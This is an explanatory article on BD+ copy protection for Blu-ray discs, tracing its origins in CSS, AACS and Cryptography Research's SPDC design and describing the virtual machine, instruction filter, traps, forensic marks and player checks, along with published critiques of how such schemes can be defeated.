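# BD+: updatable security code on Blu-ray discs and how it was circumvented

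## Disc copy protection before BD+: players, keys and revocation

BD+ is a layer of copy protection for Blu-ray, the high-definition disc format released in 2006. A disc with BD+ carries a small program that the player must run before it can show the film properly. The program can check the player for signs of tampering, and a studio can put a new version on any release. Companies that sell copying software broke the first version within months and eventually broke most of the later ones.

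The reason for putting a program on the disc lies in how two other copy protection systems work. DVDs use the Content Scramble System (CSS), which dates from about 1996. Blu-ray discs use the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), to which a studio can add BD+. CSS and AACS both depend on secret keys inside the player, but they differ in what studios can do once someone has extracted those keys.

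### A secret in the viewer's own machine

Encryption scrambles a film with a key, which is a large number, and only someone with the right key can unscramble it. AACS keys are 128 bits long, so there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, far too many to guess. In the standard case, a sender and a receiver share a key and keep it from an eavesdropper. With a film disc, the receiver is the customer, who must be able to watch the film but whom the studio suspects may copy it.

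Disc players also have to work without a network connection, so the studio cannot send a key at the moment of viewing. Every player must therefore leave the factory with all the keys it will ever need, as Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues pointed out in *Self-Protecting Digital Content* (2003). They worked for Cryptography Research, a security firm with patents on a rival design, so their verdicts on existing systems call for some caution, but this point follows from offline playback alone. *Content Protection for Optical Media* (2005), an assessment of the systems proposed for the new discs by the consultancy Independent Security Evaluators, states that, as a consequence, anyone who can play a film on a legitimate player has the means to defeat most protections eventually.

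How long it takes to extract a key depends a good deal on the player. A hardware player is a dedicated box, and its maker can bury the keys in a chip that takes skill and instruments to open. A software player is a program on a PC, and the PC's owner can pause it and inspect its memory. The programmers may disguise a key or scatter its pieces, but the player has to assemble it to decrypt anything. According to *AACS*, a January 2007 post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, a skilled engineer could extract keys from either kind of player, probably more easily from software. The work also gets faster with practice, because someone who has found the key for a few discs knows where to look on the next.

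A ripper is a program that uses such keys to decrypt the video as a player would, then saves it as an ordinary file. The first public ripper for AACS was BackupHDDVD, which a programmer using the name Muslix released in December 2006 for HD DVD, a competitor of Blu-ray that also used AACS. Princeton CITP's *AACS Decryption Code Released* (2007) explains that BackupHDDVD performed only the last step of decryption, and that users had to find the key for each film elsewhere. Writing the decryption code was easier than finding the keys, because the AACS specification was public.

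### CSS, a scheme fixed in the player

CSS put all its security in the player and applied the same rule to every film. Any device with valid keys could decrypt any disc for its region. All players of a given model had the same keys. Each disc stored 409 encrypted copies of its own disc key, and a player used its key to decrypt the copy meant for it.

The designers of CSS expected that a player key would leak some day. The studios would then press new discs without the copy of the disc key encrypted for that player key, so the leaked key could not open them. This plan failed because CSS keys had only 40 bits and its proprietary cipher proved trivial to break. In November 1999 Frank Stevenson, working from the leaked code of an early ripper, published attacks that recovered a disc key in under 18 seconds on a PC of the time and made it possible to derive all 409 valid player keys. Anyone who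 had all the keys could still open a new disc that left out the copy for one of them.

The plan might have failed even with a sound cipher. Withdrawing a key would have shut out every customer who had bought that make of player, and Kocher and colleagues doubted that the public would have tolerated this for a major manufacturer. The studios could not switch to a better cipher either, because existing players had the old one built in and could not have played discs that used a different one, so CSS stayed as it was. VideoLAN, a free-software project, still maintains a library for reading CSS discs and released a new version in July 2026.

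CSS lacked renewability, the ability to restore protection for new titles after a break without replacing the players. Renewability is a more modest goal than an unbreakable system. Kocher and colleagues compared it to the credit card business, where the magnetic stripe was fundamentally insecure but the card networks kept fraud below 0.1 percent by watching for it and reacting.

### The AACS key chain

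Eight companies, among them Sony, Intel, Disney and Warner Bros., designed AACS with renewability as a stated goal. Their licensing body, AACS LA, issues the keys. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2012), the general volume of the specification, sets out how a player gets from its own secrets to the picture:

1. The manufacturer installs a set of secret device keys, which AACS LA has supplied.
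2. The disc carries a media key block, a table of encrypted entries. The player finds the entry that applies to it, decrypts that entry with the help of its device keys, and obtains the media key. Every player in good standing arrives at the same media key, although each may start from different device keys.
3. The media key unlocks the title key. This step also involves an identifier on the pressed disc that home recorders cannot write, so a plain copy of the encrypted data will not play.
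4. The title key decrypts the video.

AACS LA revokes players through the media key block. It assigns each player to a leaf of a tree of keys, which has room for about two billion players. A player can compute every key in the tree except those on the path from its own leaf to the root.

For example, suppose a tree has only four players, with A and B on one branch and C and D on the other. Player A can compute the keys at tips B, C and D, but not the key at tip A. To revoke A, AACS LA encrypts the media key for new discs under the key at tip A. Only B, C and D can then decrypt it. To revoke both A and B, AACS LA uses the key at the fork above them, which only C and D can compute.

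The method takes up very little space. On average, a block needs 1.28 entries per revoked player, each with 16 bytes of key data, so revoking a thousand scattered players would take about 20 kilobytes on a disc that holds tens of gigabytes.

The media key block on a disc cannot be changed after pressing, so if AACS LA revokes a player's keys in June, those keys still open every disc pressed in May. The licence also delays revocation. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) reports that manufacturers must receive ninety days' notice before AACS LA revokes their keys, so that they have time to update their products.

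The keys in the chain also differ in how useful they are to an attacker. A title key opens one film, while a set of device keys opens every disc the player could play. But a title key is only 16 bytes long, so people can share it far more easily than a film, and it reveals much less than device keys do about the player it came from.

### What revocation needs in order to work

According to Independent Security Evaluators, revoking players one at a time requires that breaks be rare, or at least costly to the attacker, and that the authority know which player to revoke.

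The consultancy doubted that breaks would stay rare. Once someone has broken into one player, repeating the attack may become much easier. An attacker motivated by money has a reason to repeat it, and other attackers will probably publish the method for others to use.

AACS LA can easily identify which player to revoke if an attacker publishes device keys, because it can look them up. A careful attacker keeps the device keys private and gives out title keys instead, for example through a website that returns the title key when someone submits a disc's header. Princeton CITP's *AACS*, a post on tracing, describes how AACS can counter this. AACS LA submits a fake header that only half of all players can open. Whether or not the site returns a title key, the result rules out half of the suspects. In the simplest case, about 31 rounds would identify one player out of two billion. The site's operator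 can make this harder by using keys from several players, pretending to fail, or limiting who may send requests.

AACS traces copies of the film itself through forensic marks, small variations that identify the player used to make a copy. The studio prepares several versions of some short segments, each about a second long, and a given player can decrypt only one version of each, so the pattern of versions in a pirated copy points to its source. Independent Security Evaluators found the scheme weak under the settings proposed in 2005. AACS LA would probably need four to six films copied with the same player to identify it, and a copier could avoid identification by buying a new player from time to time or cutting out the marked segments. AACS LA later introduced a new type of media key block, which it says improves tracing over the long term, so the criticism applies mainly to the early design.

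AACS LA may hesitate to revoke a player even when it knows which one was compromised. Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007), a post on the game theory of revocation, considers an attacker who has one player's device keys and releases title keys for a few films each week. If AACS LA revokes the player, the attacker no longer has any reason to keep the device keys secret and can publish them, which lets others decrypt every disc released up to then. If AACS LA doesn't revoke it, the attacker keeps releasing title keys, but most older films stay protected. An attacker who understands this will release title keys just slowly enough to avoid revocation. The importance of this dilemma depends on how much old films are worth. According to Independent Security Evaluators, piracy does the most financial damage in the first few weeks after a release. On that view, a studio should usually accept the loss of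 its back catalogue and protect new releases.

### When a whole model fails

Both conditions can hold for an isolated break but fail in a class compromise, where an attack works on every player of one model. Suppose a manufacturer has sold 500,000 Corvid 200 players, each with its own device keys. A hobbyist discovers that a connector left over from factory testing exposes the memory that stores the keys, and posts the method online.

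AACS LA identifies one of the opened players and revokes it. The owner buys another Corvid for $150 and has new keys the same evening. AACS LA then has to trace the replacement, give notice, and wait for discs with a new media key block to reach the shops. By then hundreds of other people may have opened their Corvids. The maker can remove the connector from future units, but the units already sold will still have it.

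The alternative is to revoke the entire model. If the Corvids have a branch of the tree to themselves, a single entry in the block would revoke them all, but nearly half a million customers, almost all of them innocent, would be left with players that cannot show new films. Independent Security Evaluators thought this might be financially infeasible for studios and manufacturers. AACS is much better than CSS at shutting out one player, but when a whole model is broken, the choice is the same as it was under CSS.

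Software players avoid part of this problem. Every copy is the same program, so any attack on one is a class compromise, but the maker can update them all over the internet. The AACS specification lets several devices share one set of device keys, and a licence clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Shared Keys* allows this only for products that can receive periodic updates with fresh keys. When attackers took keys from PC players in early 2007, AACS LA expired those keys and told users to fetch new ones through an online update. Such an update replaces the keys but does not make a PC any better at hiding them, and the ripper company SlySoft could copy the first discs with the new media key block before their official release date.

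Hardware players are harder to break into and to fix. AACS LA gave them another safeguard, according to a 2007 talk by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, at an event of the German hackers' association CCC. They rely on an extra piece of data that PC drives do not read, so device keys from a compromised player would not work with an ordinary drive. The safeguard does not cover title keys, so the owner of a compromised Corvid could still publish those.

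The DVD years gave little support to the view, held by some in the industry, that strict rules for manufacturers could prevent class compromises altogether. Some makers had sold players on which a secret sequence of buttons switched off the regional lock. Kocher and colleagues attributed this to incentives, because the manufacturer gained the sale while the studios bore the loss. Independent Security Evaluators added that even one experienced manufacturer makes mistakes, and that an industry-wide standard involves many manufacturers, with a failure in a single model enough to cause a compromise. Cryptography Research had designed Self-Protecting Digital Content (SPDC), the basis of BD+, largely so that a studio could respond to a broken model with new code on its next disc while customers kept using their players.

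## The 2003 proposal to put security code on the disc, and its adoption for Blu-ray

Cryptography Research published its design for Self-Protecting Digital Content (SPDC) in April 2003, in a paper by Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe, Benjamin Jun, Carter Laren and Nate Lawson. Kocher, the firm's president, had helped design SSL 3.0, a protocol that secures purchases on the web. In the New York Times article *Plan Would Use Software, Not Devices, to Fight Piracy*, Markoff (2003) described SPDC as an attempt at a middle ground between Hollywood and Silicon Valley. PC makers were planning to build copy protection into the circuits of every machine, and could lose a lot of money if someone found a way around it. SPDC would keep the hardware simple and move the complicated part of the protection into the film's files.

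### Planning for breaks

Kocher and colleagues began by distinguishing ciphers from the systems that use them. Nobody can break a good modern cipher, even with all the computers in the world. But someone copying a disc does not need to, because the keys and the decrypted video pass through products from many manufacturers, and some of those products will contain mistakes. A successful disc format also lasts a long time, so attackers can keep looking for those mistakes. Kocher and colleagues had little hope that any complete copy protection system would stay unbroken for the life of a format.

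A designer who accepts this has to plan for what happens after a break, as credit card companies do. The card networks could push fraud even lower than 0.1 percent by refusing more suspicious purchases, but they would turn away more honest customers and earn less. They tighten security only as long as it saves more than it costs. Kocher and colleagues thought studios could tolerate a considerably higher rate than the card networks, because a studio loses possible sales to piracy rather than money it already has, and because a stolen film is harder to turn into cash than goods bought with a stolen card.

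"Self-Protecting Digital Content" notes one limit to the comparison with card networks. A card network processes each purchase and can refuse it immediately, but a studio cannot monitor playback because the player works offline. The studio therefore needs other ways to detect attacks and respond to them. Under SPDC, it learns about attacks from pirated copies and responds with new security code on later discs.

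### Moving the decisions onto the disc

Every player contains a virtual machine, a simple simulated computer that works the same way in all models. Each disc carries a program, called the content code, that runs on this machine. The player gives the content code information about itself, the disc and any connected equipment. It also decrypts data on request, using keys that the content code cannot read. The content code then determines whether and how the film will play. In CSS and AACS, the player determines this by rules that the designers set before it left the factory.

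The Corvid 200, the imaginary player with the exposed test connector, could be revoked under AACS either one unit at a time or all at once. With SPDC, the studio could put code on its next disc to recognise a Corvid and play the film only in standard definition until the owner installed an upgrade. Owners of other players would notice nothing. The studio could also ask Corvid owners for an extra verification step, show them a warning, or do nothing if few people would bother to copy the film.

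The same approach covers equipment beyond the player. A player usually re-encrypts the video before sending it to a display or another device. If someone extracts the keys from a display, a conventional player will keep sending films to anything that uses them. Content code can check what is connected to the player and block the film from being sent to anything using those keys.

The last step in the argument was that manufacturers paid for security in CSS players, but studios suffered when it failed. Cryptography Research had stopped auditing CSS players because its clients only wanted a document stating that their product was not the least secure on the market. With SPDC, the studio would pay for the content code and decide how much protection each film deserved. Manufacturers would have a reason to build better players, since studios could reserve their newest films or the best picture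 quality for players they trusted. Kocher and colleagues estimated the extra manufacturing cost at a few cents per player.

This arrangement gives studios a good deal of power over machines their customers own. One example of flexibility in the 2003 proposal was that a publisher could stop people from selling or renting the discs of a set separately, by having the code check whether the first disc had been in the player. In a December 2004 article in The Register, *Cryptography Research wants piracy speed bump on HD DVDs*, Laren imagined a message telling the owner of a revoked player that Disney films would no longer play on it and giving a number to call. He also said that the firm would rather chase professional pirates than college students, and that studios could allow private copying under the system.

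### The expected contest and its limits

Kocher and colleagues compared the contest they expected between attackers and studios to a game of chess. Attackers break the protection on some discs, and the studio works out how they did it and puts code on new discs to block the method. The attackers then look for another. In an April 2003 eWeek interview, *Cryptography Guru Paul Kocher Speaks Out*, Kocher said that a break would compromise only one film. Slides by Kocher and colleagues for a February 2004 security conference describe the aim as a stalemate in which the studio cannot win but always has a practical response.

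Discs already sold do not get the new code, so old films gradually lose their protection. The designers accepted this because the most important sales come early. According to Forbes' *Hanging the Pirates* (2005), studios earned most of their DVD money in the first three months after release. The code would therefore have protected most of this income if it took three months to break, but very little if it took a week.

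The 2003 paper also names three kinds of copying that no player or disc can prevent:

- **Perfect clones.** Professional pirates with pressing equipment can make a disc that is identical to the original, and no player can tell the two apart. Content code can reject a disc once the studio has identified it as cloned, but the authors otherwise left this problem to the police.
- **Analog recording.** Anyone can record the signal on its way to the screen and speakers. Marks in the picture may show which player it came from.
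- **File sharing.** Once someone has an unprotected copy, other people can pass it on without ever touching the disc.

File sharing limits the protection SPDC can give a film, because one person with the skill to defeat the content code can supply everyone else. The protection lasts only until the first good copy appears online. Kocher and colleagues hoped to make that copy slower and more expensive to produce, and to use tracing to make producing it more dangerous. They did not suggest that better players would solve the problem.

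### Forensic marks

Other proposals of the time relied on a watermark, a hidden signal in the film meant to stop recorders from copying it. Every recorder would need a detector, and someone would eventually take one apart. An attacker with a working detector can keep making tiny changes to the picture and testing it until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Kocher and colleagues knew of no watermark that could survive this attack.

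A forensic mark needs no detector in the recorder. The marks in SPDC work much like those in AACS, with two versions of some frames on the disc, but in SPDC the content code chooses the version based on the player's identity. The studio can make the two versions differ in any way it likes. Someone who copies the film sees only one version, so they do not know which frames have a second.

A cryptographic variant makes cheating harder. The disc carries two encrypted decoding programs that differ only in which version of a marked frame they unlock. Half of all players have keys that open the first program, and the other half can open only the second. A copier cannot get the other version by lying about the player's identity, because the player lacks the key. AACS also tied its marks to keys, but it used a common scheme, while SPDC let each studio choose new kinds of marks for each film.

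With a single copier, each mark halves the number of possible players, as in the fake-header test for AACS, so 30 marks narrow a billion players down to about one. A careful pirate would mix the versions from several players. Kocher and colleagues gave an example with four players out of a billion (N = 10^9, k = 4). The film lasts 90 minutes and has 162,000 frames, of which 1 percent, or 1,620, carry marks (p = 1,620).

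Pick any four players as suspects and look at one marked frame in the pirated copy. Each suspect has an even chance of being able to decode the version that appears there. The chance that none of the four could have done so is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/16, and in that case the studio can rule out this set of four. The set therefore survives one mark with a probability of 15/16 and all 1,620 marks with a probability of about 4 × 10^−46. A billion players form about 4 × 10^34 different sets of four. The general formula is:

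expected number of wrong sets left = (number of possible sets of k players) × (1 − 2^−k)^p

Multiplying the two figures gives about 1.6 × 10^−11. The paper rounds the number of sets up generously and gives a figure of less than 4 × 10^−10, or 4 in 10 billion. With either figure, the studio could expect only the real four to remain.

The calculation assumes that the pirates use no more than four players and that each version of a marked frame goes to a random half of all players, independently of the other marks. It also assumes that the pirated copy still shows every mark clearly, and that the pirates can neither locate the marks nor bypass the process that inserts them. The formula treats every suspect set as unrelated to the real one, although a set that contains three of the four culprits is harder to rule out than a set that contains none of them.

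### Objections on the cryptography mailing list

Within days, readers of a cryptographers' mailing list had gone through the paper. The most detailed criticism came from someone using the pseudonym Nomen Nescio. In *Re: DMCA Crypto Software*, Nomen Nescio (2003) put five players into the formula instead of four, and the expected number of wrong sets rose from less than one billionth to more than 10^20. In a later post, Nomen Nescio called the proof of security meaningless in practice because its assumptions were so easy to defeat.

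The jump is real, but it comes from keeping the number of marks at 1,620. The table shows how many marks the same formula requires to keep the expected number of wrong sets below 4 in 10 billion.

| Players combined | Marks needed | Share of frames in a 90-minute film |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 1,600 | 1% |
| 5 | about 3,800 | 2.3% |
| 6 | about 8,900 | 5.5% |
| 8 | about 45,000 | 28% |
| 10 | about 219,000 | more than one per frame |

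Each extra player more than doubles the number of marks. The studio can easily handle an increase from four players to five, but the pirates gain the advantage if they can keep adding players.

Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher, pointed the list to a 1995 scheme by Dan Boneh and James Shaw, which the SPDC paper also cites. The scheme aims only to identify at least one of the culprits. An anonymous member of the list (2003) calculated that it would need about 49,000 marks against four players and 119,000 against five, for an error rate of one in a thousand. The number of marks grows with the fourth power of the number of players. This is slower than in the SPDC formula once the group is large, but the scheme needs many more marks for small groups.

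The designers came closest to an answer in their slides of February 2004. Kocher and colleagues explained that two versions of a marked passage can differ by a single byte, so a 25-gigabyte disc has room for a virtually unlimited number of variations. The studio could also choose codes designed to resist pirates working together. This deals with the shortage of marks, since the figure of 1,620 was only an example, but it does not make the marks harder to find.

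Nomen Nescio had also raised that problem. Two people could record the analog output of two players, compare the recordings, and replace every frame that differed with a blend of its neighbours. They could find the marks without breaking any encryption. With only 1 percent of frames affected, viewers might not notice.

Comparing two players' output would not reveal every mark, though, because both show the same version of about half the marked frames. Some 810 marks would stay hidden and would identify both players. Each further player halves the number of hidden marks. With six, about 50 remain, which is still enough to pick out each player from a billion. With seven, only about 25 remain, and some two dozen innocent players would also match.

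The argument then depends on how hard it is to get seven players. A list member who signed as Bear defended the scheme in a message that Rivest (2003) quoted in full, arguing that pirates might need fifty or sixty players, which would cost a substantial amount, and that anyone who paid for them would leave a money trail. Bear also stressed that pirates have no detector to show when they have removed enough. But seven players, or even sixty, would be a modest expense for a business that sells copies, and the designers had named professional pirates as their main target.

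Others doubted that tracing would work as a business practice. Back (2003) argued that it required sellers to establish each customer's identity, which was unrealistic for a product worth a few dollars. Another message on the list replied that SPDC discs could all be identical, because the player adds its own identifier during playback. This answers the objection, but the studio then learns only which player made the copy, not who owns the player.

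Nomen Nescio also objected that a new disc can only use cryptographic functions that existing players can run fast enough, so studios could not adopt every future invention. Markowitz (2003) observed that a player that runs programs from a disc can be hacked in many more ways than one that only plays it. Nomen Nescio expected, at best, a constant struggle in which new films were fairly safe and older ones were not. The designers expected much the same, and disagreed with Nomen Nescio mainly about whether pirates would have to fear being traced.

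### The 2005 evaluation

In May 2005, Independent Security Evaluators published the study of AACS and SPDC that supplied much of the criticism of AACS in the previous section. Cryptography Research (2005) disclosed in a press release that it had commissioned the study, and said that the two companies had no other commercial links and that Independent Security Evaluators alone was responsible for the content. The study does describe weaknesses in SPDC, but Cryptography Research was selling SPDC and chose the comparison, so the study's overall conclusion deserves less weight than its technical reasoning.

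Independent Security Evaluators considered three situations, which differ in how far the attacker has got into the players.

| Situation | AACS alone | AACS with SPDC |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker has only the player's normal output | Blocks forbidden uses; marks may identify the player | Much the same |
| The attacker has opened one player, at great effort | Current films are exposed; revocation protects later ones | The attacker must also defeat the code on each disc, even before anyone has detected the break |
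| The attacker can easily open any player of one model | The attacker replaces each revoked player; only revoking the whole model stops this | The same obstacle on each disc, and new code can recognise the model, repair it or limit its picture quality |

SPDC therefore helps most when the security of a whole player model has failed, and adds little while players are secure. In the second and third situations, an attacker who has the player's keys still cannot break the protection just by publishing a film's title key for use in a simple decryption program. The attacker has to work out what the content code does or write an emulator, which is software that imitates a licensed player closely enough to pass the content code's checks.

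The consultancy described this protection as time-limited. Content code may have to run on a player that the attacker controls completely, so nobody can guarantee that it will survive a long attack. It is useful because it makes the attacker start again with the next film.

That only follows if the next film has different code. The study's section on costs suggests that, while no model has been broken, a studio could use the same content code on many films to spread the expense. Someone who defeated that code would unlock all of them. Sharing code is sensible as long as the studio can replace it quickly, but it weakens Kocher's claim that a break would compromise only one film.

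Independent Security Evaluators also identified the attack that would defeat SPDC altogether. An attacker would need an easy way to extract the keys from a legitimate player and software that imitated that player exactly. Because an emulator copies the player rather than the disc, the work of building it would carry over from one film to the next. The imitation would have to be exact because the studio could otherwise respond with new content code that tested for something the real player does and the emulator does not.

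The consultancy considered this "extremely unlikely", provided that manufacturers designed their players with care. It reasoned that nobody could reproduce every aspect of a player, including its processor and the exact timing of its operations. This argument is fair for a dedicated box with unusual chips, but much weaker for a software player, which has to run on thousands of different PCs, so the code on a disc cannot require one exact pattern of timing. The owner of the PC can also watch the program at work and copy its behaviour. The attacker's emulator does not have to be perfect, as long as it passes the tests on the discs currently in the shops.

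### Fox, the format war and the ten-year forecast

Meanwhile, two groups of companies were competing to replace the DVD, one led by Sony with Blu-ray and the other by Toshiba with HD DVD. Forbes reported in January 2005 that both favoured renewable security but had not agreed on how to provide it. Microsoft and others had suggested that players could download fixes over the internet. Kocher's firm, which had revenue of $6 million in the previous year, hoped to earn several cents per disc, or perhaps $75 million on the 1.5 billion discs then sold worldwide.

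Either Blu-ray or HD DVD could have adopted SPDC. According to Cryptography Research, subcommittees of the DVD Forum, the industry body developing HD DVD, were studying how to combine SPDC with AACS in May 2005. Blu-ray adopted SPDC under the name BD+, and HD DVD relied on AACS.

Twentieth Century Fox (2005) announced on 29 July that it would release films on Blu-ray. The studio had been on the board of the Blu-ray Disc Association since October 2004, and it called its decision a "direct result" of the association's recent adoption of protection measures that included renewable security. The HD DVD group (2005) replied the same day that its own system was equally secure and also renewable. Both sides could call their systems renewable because AACS can replace keys and BD+ can replace code as well. The group also warned that Blu-ray's system might cause playback and reliability problems. This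 concern had some basis, because BD+ requires every player to run whatever new program a studio puts on a disc.

Fox, Sony and Panasonic then worked with Kocher's engineers on the specifications, tests and rules for BD+ (Cryptography Research, *About SPDC*). The specification became final only around June 2007, about a year after the first Blu-ray players went on sale. In November 2007, the copy-protection company Macrovision announced that it would buy the SPDC technology for $45 million plus warrants (Macrovision, 2007). Toshiba gave up on HD DVD in February 2008.

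Cryptography Research notes that BD+ has been credited with a prominent role in Blu-ray's victory. There is good evidence that it influenced Fox, which publicly gave BD+ as its reason for supporting Blu-ray before either format had won. The evidence is weaker for Hollywood as a whole, because several major studios had announced support for HD DVD by mid-2005 despite its lack of replaceable code, and the two formats differed in many ways besides copy protection.

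In July 2007, before any disc with BD+ was on sale, Richard Doherty of the Envisioneering Group, a media analysis firm, predicted that BD+ would probably remain unbroken for ten years. Slashdot's *Analyst Says Blu-ray DRM Safe For 10 Years* reports the prediction at third hand, from a forum member's quotation of a trade magazine. Doherty reportedly added that if someone did break BD+, the damage would be limited to one film and one player.

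The site's readers were unimpressed and guessed that BD+ would last ten days, two weeks or ten weeks. One reader thought BD+ would be a bigger challenge than CSS or AACS, because a full break required a virtual machine that behaved exactly like the one in a real player. Another replied that the virtual machine only made the decryption method more obscure, and that security still depended on a secret inside the player. A third expected the protection to fail as long as companies kept making software players. The first commercial program to copy BD+ discs appeared within months.

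## How BD+ works: the virtual machine, the player checks and the video repair

Every Blu-ray player must support BD+, but studios choose which releases carry it, as AnandTech's *Cinavia DRM* explains. On a disc with BD+, AACS still encrypts the video, but removing only that encryption leaves a film with deliberate damage scattered through it. AnandTech gives the example of *Contagion*, which would look heavily distorted with an old version of SlySoft's ripper, AnyDVD HD, that removed only AACS. To repair the damage, a player must run the content code and pass its checks.

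Only licensed companies receive the official BD+ specifications, so outsiders know the design mainly from the designers' patent and a 2005 study by Independent Security Evaluators, who reviewed drafts of the SPDC specifications. What outsiders know about how discs use the system comes mainly from people who reverse-engineered it, including hobbyists on the Doom9 video forum. VideoLAN's *libbdplus*, an open-source research project, implements the BD+ specifications but comes without keys or certificates. These descriptions agree on the main points and differ in some counts and sizes.

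### Loading the content code

When a viewer inserts a disc, the player reads the table of contents to find out which protection system the disc uses. According to the patent by Kocher and colleagues, the player then copies a small piece of content code into memory and runs it. This code loads more code from the disc and examines the player. If it finds nothing wrong, it waits for the viewer to start the film.

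From then on, the content code runs mainly in response to events, which are notices from the player that something has happened, such as a title starting or someone pressing the eject button. The player writes the details to an agreed part of memory, and the content code processes them and returns control to the player. It must finish quickly because the film has to keep playing.

The draft that Independent Security Evaluators reviewed defined nine events, including one that accompanied every frame. The reverse-engineered description has five, which cover loading the disc, starting a title, shutting down, messages from other software in the player, and requests to compute values during playback. The specification may have changed after the draft, or the discs that the hobbyists studied may not have used every event.

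### A small computer inside the player

The virtual machine imitates a simple processor called DLX, which comes from a computer architecture textbook. It has 59 instructions for basic steps such as adding two numbers, copying a value from memory, or jumping to another part of the program. Each instruction is 32 bits long, and so is each of the 32 registers, which hold the numbers the program is working on. According to the reverse-engineered description, the machine has 4 MB of memory, although the example in the patent has 8 MB.

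Such a machine can carry out any calculation, given enough time and memory, so studios can invent new checks after the players have left the factory. It also had to use little computing power. In 2003, Kocher and colleagues considered a speed of one million instructions per second and 128 kilobytes of memory "minimal but adequate". In their 2004 slides, they estimated that the machine would use less than 4 percent of a 2.4 GHz PC's processing power, not counting the decryption that any player has to do.

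Even a slow player must keep up with the film, so a standard has to set a minimum speed, such as the patent's example of 8 million simple operations per second. Kocher and colleagues proposed a testing tool that adds up the longest time a player may take for each step and warns the studio if the slowest permitted player would fall behind. Many players would be much faster. A software player on a 2 GHz PC would manage about 50 million operations per second, by the patent's figures.

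The virtual machine shares the player with other software and with secret keys, so it masks addresses to keep content code inside its own memory. For example, 4 MB of memory ends at address 4,194,303. If the code tries to read address 5,000,000, the machine keeps only the last 22 binary digits of the address. Here that means subtracting 4,194,304, so the code reads address 805,696 instead. Any address the code uses therefore ends up inside the machine's memory. Independent Security Evaluators noted that masking takes a single operation in software, and that a hardware player can do it by holding some address lines at zero.

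### The instruction filter

Anyone can copy the content code from a disc and try to read it, normally with a disassembler, a program that translates stored numbers back into instructions. The instruction filter is meant to defeat disassemblers.

Before the virtual machine carries out an instruction, it combines the stored number with the current filter value using an operation called XOR. XOR compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Applying the same value twice restores the original number.

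Take an invented machine with four-digit instructions, in which 0001 means add, 0010 means load, 0100 means jump and 0111 means compare. The disc holds three numbers, and their meaning depends on the filter:

| Number on the disc | With filter 0100 | With filter 0010 |
|---|---|---|
| 0110 | 0010 (load) | 0100 (jump) |
| 0011 | 0111 (compare) | 0001 (add) |
| 0101 | 0001 (add) | 0111 (compare) |

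Both results could be part of a real program, so an analyst cannot tell from the numbers alone what the machine will do. The real filter has 32 digits, and the content code can change it at any time, including to a value calculated from earlier results. To read an instruction in the middle of the program, an analyst may therefore need to know what all the earlier instructions did, and the practical way to find out is to run them.

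Running the code requires a player or a good imitation of one. The content code can calculate the filter value using the player's secret keys, and an analyst without those keys then cannot decode the next stretch of code. It can also branch depending on the player model, so a single run reveals only part of the program. Independent Security Evaluators concluded that even an analyst who runs the code would have to work through it a little at a time.

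The filter gives much less protection against someone who has a working emulator with valid keys. The emulator has to undo the filter to run the code, so it can record every instruction in readable form. XOR is also weak encryption if the filter stays the same for long, because identical instructions then produce identical numbers on the disc.

### Traps and slots

Ordinary instructions can only work on data in the virtual machine's memory. The content code does everything else through traps, which are requests to the player.

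| Purpose | What content code can request |
|---|---|
| Cryptography | Decrypting data, signing a message, calculating a hash (a short fingerprint of some data), supplying a random number |
| Device discovery | The player's manufacturer, serial number, software version and public key, and details of connected equipment |
| Player memory | The contents of certain areas outside the virtual machine |
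| Slots | Permanent storage that remains after the viewer removes the disc |
| Disc and menus | Reading from the disc, checking it, and exchanging values with the menu software |
| Native code | Running a program written for the player's own processor |
| Speed | Copying or searching memory, and arithmetic with very large numbers |

The 2005 draft had 26 traps, 21 of which gave access to the device's resources. The reverse-engineered description lists 25. The traps provided for speed do work that content code could do itself, but more slowly.

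The cryptographic traps let the content code use the player's keys without reading them. In an example by Kocher and colleagues, the code selects one of the player's keys by number and supplies a second key in encrypted form. The player decrypts the second key with its own, uses it to decrypt some data, and returns only the decrypted data. With the manufacturer's help, a studio can calculate the correct result before it presses the disc. An impostor cannot collect the results in advance, because there are at least 2^128 possible inputs.

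Slots let content code store data that persists from one disc to the next. *libbdplus* provides 500 slots of 256 bytes each, about 128 kilobytes, according to its documentation, *Welcome to the BD+ library*. The designers wanted to use slots against cloned discs, which no player can tell from the originals. A clone would play normally at first. If the owner later inserted a newer disc that listed the clone's serial number, the code on the newer disc could record this in a slot. The next time the owner played the clone, its content code, copied from the original, would find the entry and could refuse to continue. The method needs a serial number that differs between copies of a film, because otherwise it would also block honest buyers' discs.

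All studios share the slots, so the player has to stop one disc from tampering with another's data. In the patent's design, each slot holds a hash of the code that may change it. When content code requests access, the player calculates the hash of the code about to run and refuses access if the hashes differ. Another studio could copy the approved code onto its own disc, but that code would still do only what the slot's creator intended. Kocher and colleagues also gave slots priorities and allowed each title only one highest-priority slot, so that no disc could fill the whole memory.

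### Checking the player's identity

Before the content code releases the repairs, it checks that it is running on a licensed player. The check uses digital signatures, which are produced with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify a signature but cannot produce one.

1. The content code requests the player's certificate. This is a small file with the player's public key, signed by the BD+ licensing authority.
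2. The content code verifies the authority's signature with the authority's public key, which comes with the code on the disc. Nobody can forge a certificate without the authority's private key.
3. The content code gives the player a random message to sign.
4. The player signs the message with its private key, and the content code verifies the result with the public key from the certificate.

The certificate alone would prove very little, because it is not secret and an impostor could copy it from a real player. The signature on the random message shows that the player also has access to the private key. The message has to be new each time, or an impostor could record one signature and reuse it.

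A correct signature proves only that the signer had access to the private key, not that the key is still in its original player or that the player is unmodified. An emulator with a stolen key passes the test, and so does a genuine player whose owner has altered it to save the decrypted film.

The test is also harder to run offline. A bank's server can generate the random message itself, but content code runs on the machine it is testing. A virtual machine always produces the same result from the same inputs, so any randomness has to come from the player. If the content code relies on the player's random number trap, an emulator can return the same number every time, and the message is no longer new.

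An impostor might also tamper with the virtual machine so that every comparison appears to succeed. Kocher and colleagues proposed adding dummy comparisons that should fail on a genuine player. A stronger defence uses the player's answer as a key for the next piece of code instead of comparing it. A wrong answer then produces gibberish, and the impostor has no single yes-or-no decision to change. Neither defence helps against an impostor with valid keys.

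The check at least forces an emulator to use a real player's identity. Once the studio knows which one, new discs can reject it. This form of revocation has the same limits as revocation in AACS, so the designers also gave content code ways to examine how a player behaves.

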